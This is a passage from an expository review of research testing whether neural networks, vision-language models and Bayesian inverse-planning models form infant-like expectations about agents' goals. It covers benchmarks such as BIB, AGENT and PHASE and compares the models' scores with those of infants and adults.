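The two scores could still be compatible, because only the multi-agent task has familiarisation trials that rule out a preference for a place. If IRENE treats objects and places as equally likely goals, it would score about 50% on the goal-directed task but could still learn the agent's preference in the multi-agent task. The training experiments offer some support for this explanation. IRENE did well on the multi-agent task only when its training included both videos of agents choosing between objects and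 videos of one agent replacing another, so it seems to have drawn on both kinds. It still did poorly with some combinations that included both. Its score on the goal-directed task stayed between about 46% and 50% whatever the training.

A stripped-down version of IRENE makes this explanation less likely. Bortoletto and colleagues removed all the links except those between neighbouring shapes, so the agent often had no link to anything else in the scene. This version scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task, but it predicted where agents go poorly, scoring 31.7% and 37.6% on the efficient-agent task. It also scored only 41.1% on the inaccessible-goal task, which has the same familiarisation trials as the multi-agent task. If it had learned the agent's preference from those trials, its prediction error should have been high when the agent passed up the preferred object even though it was within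 reach.

A network can therefore score nearly perfectly on the multi-agent task without learning what the agent prefers. The two test videos show different agents moving to the same kind of target, so a network will pass if it predicts new agents slightly better than familiar ones. The stripped-down version also scored 99.7% on the inefficient-agent task, where both test videos again show the same behaviour and differ only in what came before them.

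IRENE's 74.9% shows that its errors depend on whether the agent is new, but not that the network connects a preference with an agent. One could test for that connection with videos, already in BIB, in which both agents go to the original agent's *preferred* object. A network that ties the preference to the original agent should have a lower prediction error for that agent than for the new one. If IRENE's error is still higher for the original agent, preference does not explain the difference.

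The results for IRENE and the frame transformer also show that labelling the agent is neither sufficient nor necessary for the goal expectation. IRENE failed the goal-directed task even though its input identifies the agent, while the frame transformer usually passed from pixels alone.

### Next to the infants

To compare the three early networks with eleven-month-olds, Stojnić and colleagues trained five copies of each network and calculated its distance from the infants over the six tasks:

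distance = √[(1/6) Σ (network's score − infants' score)²]

Each score is the average for the unexpected outcome, in standard deviations. The distance was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP, compared with 0.143 for the imaginary observer that is never surprised. Because the measure penalises confidence, these distances are not good evidence that the networks are less infant-like than that observer.

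The direction of surprise is more informative on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks, where the infants reliably showed an expectation. On both tasks, the video transformer and the frame transformer usually had higher surprise for the outcomes that surprised the infants more. The recurrent networks, IRENE and BC-MLP matched the infants only on the efficient-agent task. On the goal-directed task, BC-MLP's surprise was in the opposite direction to the infants'.

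Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE's expectations generally align with the infants' on four tasks. On all but one of these, the efficient-agent task, the infants showed no significant difference, so there is no clear expectation for IRENE to match. Hein and Diepold's suggestion that their network treats inefficient agents much as the infants did has the same problem.

### ToMnet-G on AGENT

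Shu and colleagues tested one neural network, an extension of ToMnet called ToMnet-G, on AGENT. The network's input is AGENT's own description of each scene, which labels the agent. It predicts the agent's whole path, and its surprise score is the distance between the predicted path and the real one. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but they could not reproduce the original set-up without its code. As of 2024, they knew of no other paper that had used AGENT.

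The next table compares ToMnet-G's percentage accuracy with the estimate for a single adult. The third column shows the network's accuracy after training on every type of trial. For the fourth column, it trained on a single scenario, without the type of trial on which it was tested. For the last, its training left out the whole scenario on which it was tested.

| Scenario | Single adult | Trained on everything | Type left out | Scenario left out |
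|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95 | 84 | 75 | 71 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 98 | 66 | 65 |
| Unobserved constraints | 92 | 89 | 69 | 73 |
| Cost and reward | 87 | 89 | 48 | 75 |
| Overall | 91 | 90 | 65 | 71 |

With full training, ToMnet-G matched a single adult overall, but its average for goal preferences is misleading because it used a shortcut. It scored 100% on the two types of trial where the less preferred object is harder to reach, but only 57% and 67% on the two where both objects take equal effort. Shu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to expect the agent to avoid the harder obstacle. So even on familiar types of trial, ToMnet-G had only a weak expectation about the agent's goal. When Shu and colleagues left the whole goal-preference scenario out of training, it scored 37% and 63% on the two equal-effort types.

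ToMnet-G did better at inferring a preference from effort. On the type of cost-and-reward trial where both objects are equally easy to reach at test, it scored 82%, the same as a single adult, so it must have used the agent's earlier effort as a clue. But the skill did not transfer. Its score fell to 48% when that type of trial was left out of training, and to 55% when the whole cost-and-reward scenario was left out.

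The other type of cost-and-reward trial puts a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object. A network that had never seen any cost-and-reward trials scored 95% on this type, while one trained only on cost-and-reward trials in which both objects were equally easy to reach scored 48%. The first network probably did better because it had learned from the goal-preference trials to avoid hard obstacles, which the second network's training gave it no chance to learn.

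ToMnet-G's expectation of efficiency was also narrow, although it scored 98% with full training. In four of the five types of efficiency trial, the surprising video shows a needless detour, so a network trained only on those four can succeed by expecting the straighter path. When Shu and colleagues tested such a network on the fifth type, where the surprising agent passes straight through a wall, it scored 5%, meaning that in 95% of the pairs it rated the agent that went around the wall as more surprising than the one that went through it.

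## Telling agents from objects that are merely moved

In BIB and AGENT, the moving shape is always an agent. A network can therefore do well by learning how moving shapes behave, without learning that only some moving things have goals. Infants do make that distinction, as Woodward found when she replaced the actor's hand with an inanimate object.

To test more directly whether a model has a concept of an agent, researchers can show it two shapes that travel the same path to the same object. One shape starts moving by itself, and something pushes the other. After the objects swap places, a model with the concept should expect the first shape to go to the same object as before, but should not expect this of the second shape. A rule based only on paths, places or colours can't give both answers, because the shapes differ only in how they started moving.

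### Self-started movement as a cue

Infants notice early on whether a thing moves itself. Markson and Spelke, in *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, showed seven-month-olds a wind-up toy animal that moved on its own and another that an experimenter moved by hand. When the toys later stood still, the infants looked longer at the one that had moved itself. They still remembered which was which after 15 minutes.

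Infants also infer causes they cannot see. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (2022) describes experiments in which an inanimate object flew out from behind a screen. Infants of seven to ten months expected to find a hand behind the screen, but not another inanimate object. They had no such expectation when the flying object had fur, eyes and legs, presumably because it could have launched itself.

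Infants can treat a thing as an agent just because it starts moving by itself. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, discuss a 2005 experiment by Luo and Baillargeon in which five-month-olds saw a box start moving across a table on its own. In a version of Woodward's test, the infants then expected the box to keep approaching the same object. Csibra, Gergely and others argued in 1999 that infants also attribute goals to things they haven't seen start by themselves, if those things move efficiently towards an outcome.

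### The spinner tasks

The test suite by Li and colleagues adds eight tasks to BIB's, and two of them use this contrast. A spinner turns constantly in the grid, and two target objects stand still. In the agent version, a shape near the spinner starts moving by itself. In the object version, the shape stays still until the spinner hits it. In both versions, the shape then moves until it touches a target, and it touches the same target on the same side in all eight familiarisation trials.

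At test the targets have swapped places, and a grey square hides the shape's starting position. The observer can't see whether the spinner hits the shape, so it has to remember how the shape started moving earlier. The shape then emerges and goes straight to one of the targets. The expected outcome in the agent version is that it goes to the same target as before, in its new place, while in the object version it goes to the same place as before.

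The frame transformer, which had scored 73.7% on BIB's goal-directed task, scored 40.8% in the agent version and 53.5% in the object version. Because the two versions have opposite correct answers, it favoured the old place in 59.2% of pairs when the shape had started by itself and in 53.5% when the spinner had pushed it. It therefore favoured the old place slightly more for the agent than for the object, when it should have done so less.

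A model that ignored how the shape started would have the same expectation in both versions, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Suppose a model has learned that an agent goes to the same object with a probability of 0.77 and a pushed shape with a probability of 0.05, but cannot tell which it is watching and thinks both equally likely. Then

P(same object) = 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.41

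This model would favour the old place every time, even though it has learned how agents and pushed shapes behave. A model that always told the two apart would have accuracies adding up to 200%. The transformer's add up to 94.3%, so there is no sign that it attributed goals to one shape but not the other.

The object version also requires more than infants have shown, because Woodward's infants had no clear expectation about where the inanimate object would go. By that standard, a score near 50% is acceptable in the object version, and the transformer fails in the agent version.

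The background videos used to train the transformer show that objects move when a spinner hits them, and that agents prefer particular objects. But they leave out the same combination as BIB's videos do, and the transformer receives only every 25th frame, so the moment of contact may fall between two frames. Li and colleagues also tested no other network on these tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about what models can learn from prediction. But it casts doubt on the transformer's success on BIB, because the same network no longer showed the expectation about the swapped objects once the scene contained a spinner and a hidden start.

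### Copying, helping and believing

The other six tasks involve several agents.

| Task | Expected outcome | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social approach | Agent copies the movements of the agent it approached earlier | 38.6 |
| Instrumental approach | Unclear, because the same movements also lead to an object | 50.2 |
| Helping | Agent approaches its helper, not a bystander | 60.7 |
| Hindering | Agent approaches a bystander, not its hinderer | 58.3 |
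| True belief | Agent looks for an object where it saw the object go | 97.5 |
| False belief | Agent looks for an object where it last saw it | 2.4 |

In the two approach tasks, an agent first approaches one of two others. Those two later move in distinctive ways, and the first agent copies one of them. The transformer more often predicted that it would copy the one it had *not* approached, and Li and colleagues offer no explanation. In the instrumental version, the copied movement could also be an efficient way to reach a new object, so copying is weaker evidence of affiliation. Unpublished work suggests that infants have no expectation when the copied action has a physical effect on an object, so 50% is again a reasonable score.

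In the helping task, one agent removes a barrier between another agent and its goal while a bystander does nothing. In the hindering task, an agent puts the barrier in the way instead. The transformer scored modestly above chance on both. It could not have done this just by expecting the blocked agent to approach whichever agent had acted, because that rule fails the hindering task.

Pixel error may understate what the transformer learned here. In one hindering video, it correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander, but drew the agent at the wrong corner. Li and colleagues trace the mistake to the training videos, where the main agent always starts near the top in scenes with hindering. The comparison with infants is loose, though, because much of the infant research concerns whom infants themselves prefer. In a 2013 experiment by Hamlin, for example, one puppet opened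 the way to an object that a third puppet preferred, and another opened the way to an object that the third puppet did not prefer. Ten-month-olds more often reached for the puppet that had opened the way to the preferred object.

The belief tasks take place in two rooms. During familiarisation the agent always finds its object in the same room, although grey screens sometimes hide the object from it. At test, a second agent moves the object to the other room. The first agent is there to see this in the true-belief task but is away in the false-belief task.

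The transformer expected the agent in the object's new room in 97.5% of true-belief pairs, where the agent had seen the move, and 97.6% of false-belief pairs, where it had not. The same expectation, that the agent goes where the object is, therefore produced both the 97.5% score on true beliefs and the 2.4% score on false beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that the network may lack any notion of false belief, or may not have learned that screens limit what an agent can see. Neither would make it less capable than an infant under one, since the best-known evidence that infants track false beliefs comes from 15-month-olds.

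These scores also show that the transformer can expect an agent to leave its usual place and follow an object. But there is only one object in the two rooms, so the rule "agents go to the object" is enough to produce them. With two targets and a spinner, the transformer would have had to keep track of which target the shape had approached and whether the shape was an agent.

### A network that learns animacy first

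Treger and Ullman asked whether a network is better at predicting what animate things do if it learns to recognise them first. They reported their experiments in *From Infants to AI* in March 2025 and added a comparison between people and large models in a 2026 revision.

Their task, adapted from Woodward's, uses sequences of still pictures. Each picture contains two objects and an actor, either animate (such as a girl or a dog) or inanimate (such as a suitcase or a flower). The actor goes to one object, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. In this artificial world, animate actors always go to the same object again, while inanimate ones always repeat their path.

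An image model turns each picture into words such as "cake", "bag" and "girl", and a language model learns to make the prediction from them. The words serve only as placeholders, and strings of zeros and ones worked about as well. Treger and Ullman's "naive" network receives only these words. Their "cognitive" network also receives a label for the actor's type, as in "animate girl".

| What the network had to predict | Training examples | Cognitive network (%) | Naive network (%) |
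|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar actors with new objects | 320 | 100 | about 80 |
| The same, with more data | 1,280 | 100 | 87 |
| Familiar actors, after seeing how each responds to a swap | 640 | nearly 100 | 58 |
| The same, after retraining | 640 more | 100 | 75 |
| New actors, after retraining | 640 more | 100 | 65 |
| New layout, after retraining | 640 more | nearly 100 | 68 |
| New layout and new actors, after retraining | 640 more | nearly 100 | 63 |

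A network that ignored the actor's type would score 50%, so the naive network did learn something. With familiar actors, it could succeed by memorising which ones follow objects, such as the girl, and which do not, such as the suitcase. New actors are the better test because the network has to work out from one earlier episode whether the actor followed the object or repeated its path. This requires combining several facts, such as where the object was before and after the swap and where the actor went, none of which is informative alone. The cognitive network can skip this step because the label already specifies which rule applies.

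In another experiment, Treger and Ullman labelled goals instead of animacy. Every actor was animate and appeared ten times with the same preferred object and a changing alternative. A network that received the goal as part of its input ("girl with goal cake") soon made perfect predictions, because it only had to find the named object. The network without the label reached about 82% accuracy after training on 320 examples. It had evidently learned many of the actors' preferences from their choices alone, although it had to learn largely from scratch for new actors.

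In the most informative experiment, both networks received the same pictures, with no labels in the input. Each sequence began with two extra pictures in which the actor either changed place, which represented self-propelled motion, or stayed still. The cognitive network first learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate from these pictures, using 320 training examples. It then learned the prediction task from another 640 examples and was almost perfect. The naive network, which learned the whole task at once, scored about 60% with 640 examples, 74% with 1,280 and 85% with the largest set.

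This cue is simpler than the one in the spinner tasks. No picture shows anything pushing an actor, so the network only has to distinguish moving from resting, without identifying what caused a movement. It could not have learned from these sequences that a moving thing may be passive.

### Is the concept supplied or acquired?

On one reading, Treger and Ullman gave the cognitive network the concept of animacy, because they chose the distinction and trained the network with labels marking which actors were animate. The naive network had the same pictures and did much worse, so prediction alone did not teach it the same distinction from a similar amount of data. Most of the improvement in Doering and colleagues' pedestrian model also came from labels. If infants start with core knowledge of agents, as Spelke holds, evolution would have supplied their concept of agents.

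The other reading is that the network acquired most of what makes animacy a useful concept. Treger and Ullman stress that the labels are bare markers that could as well be "goo" and "not goo". The labels don't indicate that animate actors pursue objects. The network learned that by predicting what the actors did. A network might also learn the category itself without labels, because predicting video already requires keeping track of what is moving. The naive network kept improving with more data, which suggests that learning animacy first reduces the number of examples needed but may not be essential.

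Both readings are partly right. The researchers supplied the category, and the network learned its consequences. The naive network's results matter more for whether "agent" is a natural abstraction, because nobody told that network which distinction to draw. But it could have reached 85% accuracy with either a general category or a set of narrower rules. A fairer test of learning animacy first would train the network to predict raw movement without labels, then check whether this helped it learn what actors do after a swap. Teaching an irrelevant category first, such as colour, would help show how much of the benefit comes from animacy in particular.

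Part of Treger and Ullman's own explanation is that networks need more data to learn a complicated function, and learning animacy first divides one complicated function into two simpler ones. Animacy would then be a useful intermediate step for many learners, even those that could eventually manage without it.

### People and vision-language models

For the 2026 revision, Treger and Ullman made 200 short videos and showed one to each of 200 adults. In half of the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed an inanimate actor, such as a ball, which came to rest near one of the objects. The objects then swapped places, and participants chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next. Eight vision-language models, which take images and text as input, received up to ten frames from each video and the same choice.

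The next table converts the published accuracies into the percentage of videos in which each observer expected the actor to go to the *same object*. An observer that ignored the difference between the two kinds of video would have about the same percentage in both columns.

| Observer | Animate actor (%) | Pushed actor (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |
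| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |

Treger and Ullman emphasise the models' low scores on animate actors. They say six of the eight models scored between 35% and 53% on these, but their results show only five in that range. All eight could tell animate from inanimate actors when asked, with an average accuracy of 98%, so a model could recognise an actor as animate and still make the wrong prediction about it.

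The newer models look better on the differences in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 usually predicted that even animate actors would return to the old place, but it predicted this far more often for pushed ones, so it did distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the adults' difference, and Qwen 3.5 Plus exceeded it. The four models with no sensible difference are older or smaller. Treger and Ullman also compare the models with infants, whom they put at about 75% on animate actors, but Woodward measured looking times, which do not give such a percentage.

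The videos do not isolate self-started movement. A girl looks animate before she moves, and a visible pendulum distinguishes the pushed actors, so a model could rely on either cue. Training on text may also have taught it what girls and balls usually do. A stricter test would cross the cues by including a ball that starts moving by itself and a girl pushed by the pendulum. Using abstract shapes, as in the spinner tasks, would remove the appearance cue.

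### Hands in a child's view

Among generic predictors, the closest results from 2025 and 2026 concern hands that move objects. In *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*, Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 800 hours of video from children's head-mounted cameras, then tested whether the models could predict how a hand's movement would affect an object. The models that used an intermediate representation of motion succeeded, as did those trained on more varied video. The other models trained on the children's video could predict that a single object would hold together as it moved, but failed the remaining tests. The test was small, with ten examples in each of five categories, and the models relied on components trained on other data.

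A later paper, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), trains a network without those components on 868 hours of such video from 34 children. The network receives one complete frame and a random tenth of the patches of another frame, less than half a second later, and is trained only to predict the rest with minimal squared pixel error. When the researchers gave it the position of a hand in the second frame, it predicted what would happen to the objects with nearly perfect accuracy in most categories. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well.

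Aw and colleagues also examined the network's attention, and found several components that consistently followed the hand while the network predicted the object's movement. So a predictor trained without labels can learn to connect a passive object's movement with its cause. But the researchers gave the network the hand's new position, and did not test whether it could predict where the hand would go or infer why. The network may treat the hand as no more of an agent than a stick. One could run the test in reverse by revealing only that the object had moved, and checking whether the network predicts a hand for an inanimate object but not for an animal. This would resemble the experiments with objects that fly out from behind a screen.

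*MoRight* (2026) describes a video generator trained to infer both consequences from actions and actions from consequences. The researchers divide the motion in each video into an active part, such as a hand pushing, and a passive part, such as an object sliding away. They withhold one part at random and train the model to produce the whole video. The model's input does not mark which part is which, but the researchers have already separated them when they choose what to withhold. Like the animacy labels, this division gives the learner a distinction that infants in the spinner's world would have to draw for themselves.

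## Models with goals and planning built in

Some designers build in the assumption that agents have goals and plan how to reach them, which gives a model much more than a category such as "animate". The model then only has to infer what a particular agent wants and how efficiently it moves. Such models cannot show whether prediction alone leads to the concept of an agent, but they show how well a model can do on the tests when the concept is built in.

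All of these models use inverse planning and, like Baker and colleagues, assume that agents usually avoid unnecessary cost.

### One BIB episode, step by step

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* describes a model with several levels. The top level represents an agent's lasting traits, which are its preferences among objects and its efficiency. The preferences determine which goal the agent is likely to have on a given trial, and the goal and efficiency determine its likely steps. The model starts with a prior over the traits and updates it after each trial.

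Suppose that in the goal-directed task, object A is six steps to the agent's left and object B is six steps to its right. A planner computes how many steps the agent needs to reach each object. A step to the left leaves A five steps away and B seven. If the agent wants A, going left saves two steps compared with going right, so with β = 1 the odds of a step left are exp(2), or about 7 to 1. If the agent wants B, the odds are about 1 to 7. A single step left therefore raises the odds that the agent wants A by a factor of about 7, and two steps raise them by a factor of about 55.

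By the end of the trial, the model is almost certain of the goal and can update its estimate of the agent's preferences. With one simple prior, which favours strong preferences, the probability that the agent will choose A again after choosing it *k* times in *n* trials is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). After eight trials in which the agent always chose A, this is 8.5/9, or about 0.94. The objects then swap places and the planner computes a new route to A. The surprise is 0.08 bits if the agent goes to A and 4.2 bits if it goes to B.

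The familiarisation trials are consistent with the agent wanting either the object or the left side. The model's designers included only objects as candidate goals, so its success on this task follows directly from its design.

The model estimates efficiency from the same steps. Eight short routes suggest an efficient agent, while eight pointless detours suggest a careless one, so another detour is not very surprising. The networks' training data included no careless agents, but the hierarchical model does not need such examples because its prior already gives careless agents some probability.

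The same structure also handles the remaining tasks. A new agent has its own traits, so the first agent's choices reveal little about what the new agent will do. When barriers enclose the preferred object, the planner finds no route to it. If the planner includes the rule that the key removes the green barrier, fetching the key makes sense only when the barrier is in the way.

The model combines three measures of surprise into one plausibility score for each test video. Its accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.7% across BIB's tasks, whereas every neural network tested on BIB was near or below chance on at least one of them. The high scores also show that the tasks are consistent with each other, since one set of assumptions about agents is enough to pass them all.

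### BIPaCK on AGENT

Shu and colleagues tested a model of this kind, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), on AGENT alongside ToMnet-G. BIPaCK uses the approximate position, size and colour of everything in the scene to build a rough copy of it in a physics engine, a program that simulates how bodies move and collide. In this copy, obstacles are boxes, and the agent and the objects are spheres.

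The model then tries different values for how much the agent wants each object and how much it minds effort. For each combination, a planner finds the path with the highest utility:

utility = reward for reaching the object − cost of the movement

BIPaCK gives more weight to combinations whose paths resemble those in the familiarisation video. At test, it uses the weighted combinations to simulate what the agent might do. It measures surprise as the average distance between the simulated paths and the real one.

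BIPaCK scored 99% on goal preferences, 97% on action efficiency, 90% on unobserved constraints and 95% on cost and reward. Its overall accuracy was 96%, compared with an estimated 91% for a single adult. It also scored at least 97% on the two types of goal trial where both objects take equal effort to reach, which ToMnet-G had mostly failed.

BIPaCK's accuracy across AGENT's 13 trial types correlated with the adults' accuracy at about 0.55, while the correlation for ToMnet-G was close to zero. BIPaCK therefore tended to have trouble with the same trial types as people. This is only suggestive, because there were just 13 types and BIPaCK made almost no mistakes on most of them.

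### Two agents that push, help and get in the way

*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) contains 500 generated animations of two agents struggling over the same object, which BIB and AGENT do not show. The animations are in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. The agents are trapezoids that move among walls, coloured landmarks and circles they can drag. Each agent sees only what lies in a cone in front of it, and some are too weak to move a circle alone.

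An agent may want to reach a landmark, take a circle to one, or approach or avoid the other agent. It may also want to help or hinder the other agent, which the simulator expresses with a weight α:

reward = (1 − |α|) × reward from own goal + α × reward from the other's goal − cost

The agent pursues its own goal when α = 0, adopts the other agent's goal when α = 1, and works against that goal when α = −1.

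The model for interpreting these animations is called SIMPLE (Simulation, Planning and Local Estimation). It guesses both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths, then runs a planner and a physics engine to produce the movements that would follow. The closer these are to the animation, the more probable the guess:

P(animation | guess) ∝ exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed movements)

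There are too many combinations to try them all, so SIMPLE starts with 15 guesses based on cues such as which landmark an agent approached, and revises them over six rounds. In each round, it tends to pick a stretch of the animation that a guess reproduces badly and propose a new guess from that stretch alone. This helps when, for example, two agents end up locked together and only their earlier movements show where each was going.

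*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SIMPLE with 200 adults on 100 of the animations. The adults chose each agent's goal from a list of 36 and judged whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average they identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations. SIMPLE was the most accurate model. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the adults' on relations, or on goals in three of the four kinds of scenario.

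The exception was scenarios in which the agents wanted to take the same circle to different landmarks. In these scenarios, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for adults, and often inferred that one agent was only trying to thwart the other.

The earlier paper by Netanyahu and colleagues reports higher figures, 87% of goals for SIMPLE and 97% for people. The 97% is not comparable with the later 78%, because it is based on the most common answer in a group of viewers instead of each viewer's own answers.

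SIMPLE also reproduced much of the adults' uncertainty. Its probabilities correlated with the shares of adults who chose each answer at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while the correlations for all the other models were below 0.6. The correlation for goals is somewhat inflated, because most of the 36 options are implausible for any given agent and ruling them out raises the correlation, but this is also true for the other models. SIMPLE's correlations were still lower than those between the answers of two random halves of the adults, which were 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations.

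### Where the other models went wrong

Ying, Huang and colleagues tested two neural models. One of them, SocialGNN, is a graph network, which represents agents, objects and landmarks as linked points. The researchers trained it to identify goals and relations in these animations. When two agents pulled a circle in different directions, it got none of the relations right and often labeled the struggle as cooperation. The mistake is understandable for a model that relies on patterns of movement, because agents fighting over a circle move together much as they would if they were carrying it.

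The other neural model, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a description of the animated world and the list of possible goals but was not trained on the animations. It also did poorly when agents competed for a circle.

Neither result is strong evidence about what networks can learn. The dataset has only 320 training animations, compared with BIB's 28,000 background episodes, and SocialGNN was trained to name goals rather than predict what would happen next.

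In a third comparison, the researchers tested a version of inverse planning that keeps goals and planning but has no physics. It works from facts such as "the agent is touching the circle" or "the circle is on the landmark". When the agents were acting independently, it was good at recognising that their relation was neutral, but it identified only 35% of their goals. This is well above chance with 36 options, but far below SIMPLE's accuracy. A model that assumes agents have goals still needs information about what they can physically do.

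Prediction also improved with SIMPLE's assumptions. Netanyahu and colleagues gave models five seconds of an animation and had them predict the next five. SIMPLE's average position error was 3.84 units, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for two networks designed to predict the paths of pedestrians. Tracking goals could therefore make predictions much more accurate in a world like the animated one. How much of SIMPLE's advantage came from tracking goals is uncertain, because it also had a physics engine, while the networks had to learn about collisions from a few hundred examples.

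### Do the models know too much about the tests?

SIMPLE interprets the animations with the same planner and physics engine that generated them, and this is the most serious objection to it. If it infers the agents' goals and strengths correctly, its simulation will almost inevitably resemble the animation. People watching the animations lack this advantage, as would any model interpreting the behavior of real people.

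Part of the reply is that the simulated agents behave much as people do. Netanyahu and colleagues had three people control the agents in 100 matching scenes, and another 186 people watched either these recordings or the original animations. The viewers' most common answer was the right goal for 96.5% of the human-controlled agents and 97% of the simulated ones. Viewers also rated how likely people were to behave that way on a five-point scale, and the averages were 4.06 for the human-controlled agents and 3.98 for the simulated ones. SIMPLE's assumptions therefore seem to suit human players too, at least in this small world. A more direct test would be to run SIMPLE on the human players' recordings.

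BIPaCK is less open to this objection, because its physics engine is not the one that produced AGENT's videos and its boxes and spheres only approximate the original shapes. But it still shares AGENT's assumption that agents weigh rewards against costs. The hierarchical model also makes this assumption, and its efficient agents follow much the same rule as BIB's. Some of this overlap is intended, because the rules in both test suites come from infant experiments. A model that uses those rules therefore also shares the expectations that researchers attribute to infants.

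Another objection is that these models don't have to find the agent. Stojnić and colleagues point out that the Bayesian approach is difficult to apply to BIB's videos because a video does not identify the agents and objects in it. The hierarchical model avoids this difficulty by reading files that describe each scene. Infants don't have such files. The frame transformer didn't either, and it usually passed the goal-directed task from pixels alone.

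Still, scene descriptions cannot explain most of the difference in scores. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE's input from the same kind of file, yet IRENE scored near chance on the goal-directed task. ToMnet-G also had scene descriptions. Both networks lacked the assumption that agents plan to reach preferred objects.

A separate problem is that the hierarchical model's designers fitted its plausibility score on 220 synthetic episodes that resemble BIB's tests. These episodes include implausible behaviour, which Gandhi and colleagues had kept out of the background training. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore declined to compare IRENE with this model, saying that it makes strong assumptions and uses a "tailored definition of expectedness".

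They were right not to put the scores side by side, but the fitting probably explains little of the model's success. The score comes from logistic regression, a simple method that here only learns how much weight to give each measure of surprise. It could not have learned about goals or planning from 220 episodes. Some weighting is also hard to avoid, because a path's probability shrinks with every step, so a long but sensible path can look more surprising than a short, odd one. Testing each measure on its own, without fitting, would be an easy way to check how much the fitting matters.

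### Letting a language model write the assumptions

Researchers usually build these models by hand for one particular world. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that automates part of this work. A vision-language model reads the instructions and images that people received in an experiment and writes a formal description of the scene, the available actions, and the goals and beliefs the agent might have. An inverse-planning program then uses this description to infer what the agent probably wants or believes.

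The table shows the correlations between three systems' judgments and people's. In the first experiment, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. In the second, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. In the others, a player collects keys to reach one of four gems. In the last column, the vision-language model writes the same kind of description but then answers the questions itself.

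| What people judged | LIRAS | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS without inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Student's preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Value of the packages to the astronaut | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Cost of the terrain to the astronaut | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Player's goal, one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Player's goal, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
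| Player's goal, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Player's goal, keys of a different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Goal of two players working together | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The last column shows that a description of the agent was of limited use to this vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a program to do the inference. An explicit planner is not always necessary, though, because o3, which has no separate planning program, did slightly better than LIRAS on three of the nine sets of judgments.

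The experiment with reusable keys shows what the planner contributes. In one maze, the player walks past some nearby blue keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, this route suggests that the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken the nearby keys. If keys are reusable, the distant key is just as useful for reaching gem A, and both people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The other systems generally still chose B.

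LIRAS only partly addresses the complaint about hand-built models. It reads images one grid cell at a time, and its instructions have to list the possible actions. Its designers also still supply the central assumption that agents act efficiently on consistent beliefs.

### Built in is not the same as innate

The concept of an agent who plans, combined with a reasonable model of the physical world, is enough to pass these tests. This does not show that infants are born with the concept, because a programmer can build in something children learn as easily as something evolution provided, and the hierarchical model would score the same either way. The model also passes tasks on which eleven-month-olds showed no clear expectation, so its accuracy is not evidence that infants reason the way it does.

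The results also don't rule out that prediction could produce the concept. Shu and colleagues concluded from AGENT that a model needs representations of how agents plan, but allowed that it might learn them instead of having them built in.

A network that acquired infant-like expectations might not have to plan as SIMPLE does. SIMPLE runs around 90 simulations of each animation, and in each one its planner tries many possible futures before every action. Ying, Huang and colleagues doubt that this is how people recognise a chase or a quarrel so quickly. They suggest training a network to give SIMPLE's answers directly, without simulation. However, such a network would learn from answers that already include goals, so its success would not show whether prediction is enough. To test that, one could train a generic predictor on many thousands of these animations and see whether its errors fall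 to SIMPLE's level.

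## Video models trained on natural footage

Natural footage shows people cooking, playing sport and repairing things, so a model trained on it has far more behaviour to learn from than one trained on BIB or AGENT, which show a few shapes in a small artificial world. The best evidence that such a model can acquire infant-like expectations is about objects, not agents. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, on videos in which objects vanish, change shape or otherwise break the laws of physics (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025).

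### Predicting features instead of pixels

V-JEPA consists of two networks that train together. The encoder turns patches of video into features, which are lists of numbers. During training, the program hides a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip. The encoder processes what is left, and the second network, the predictor, guesses the features of the hidden part:

error = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − slow encoder(hidden part) |

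The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all features. The slow encoder is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's with a delay. It helps prevent the networks from bringing the error to zero by giving every video the same features.

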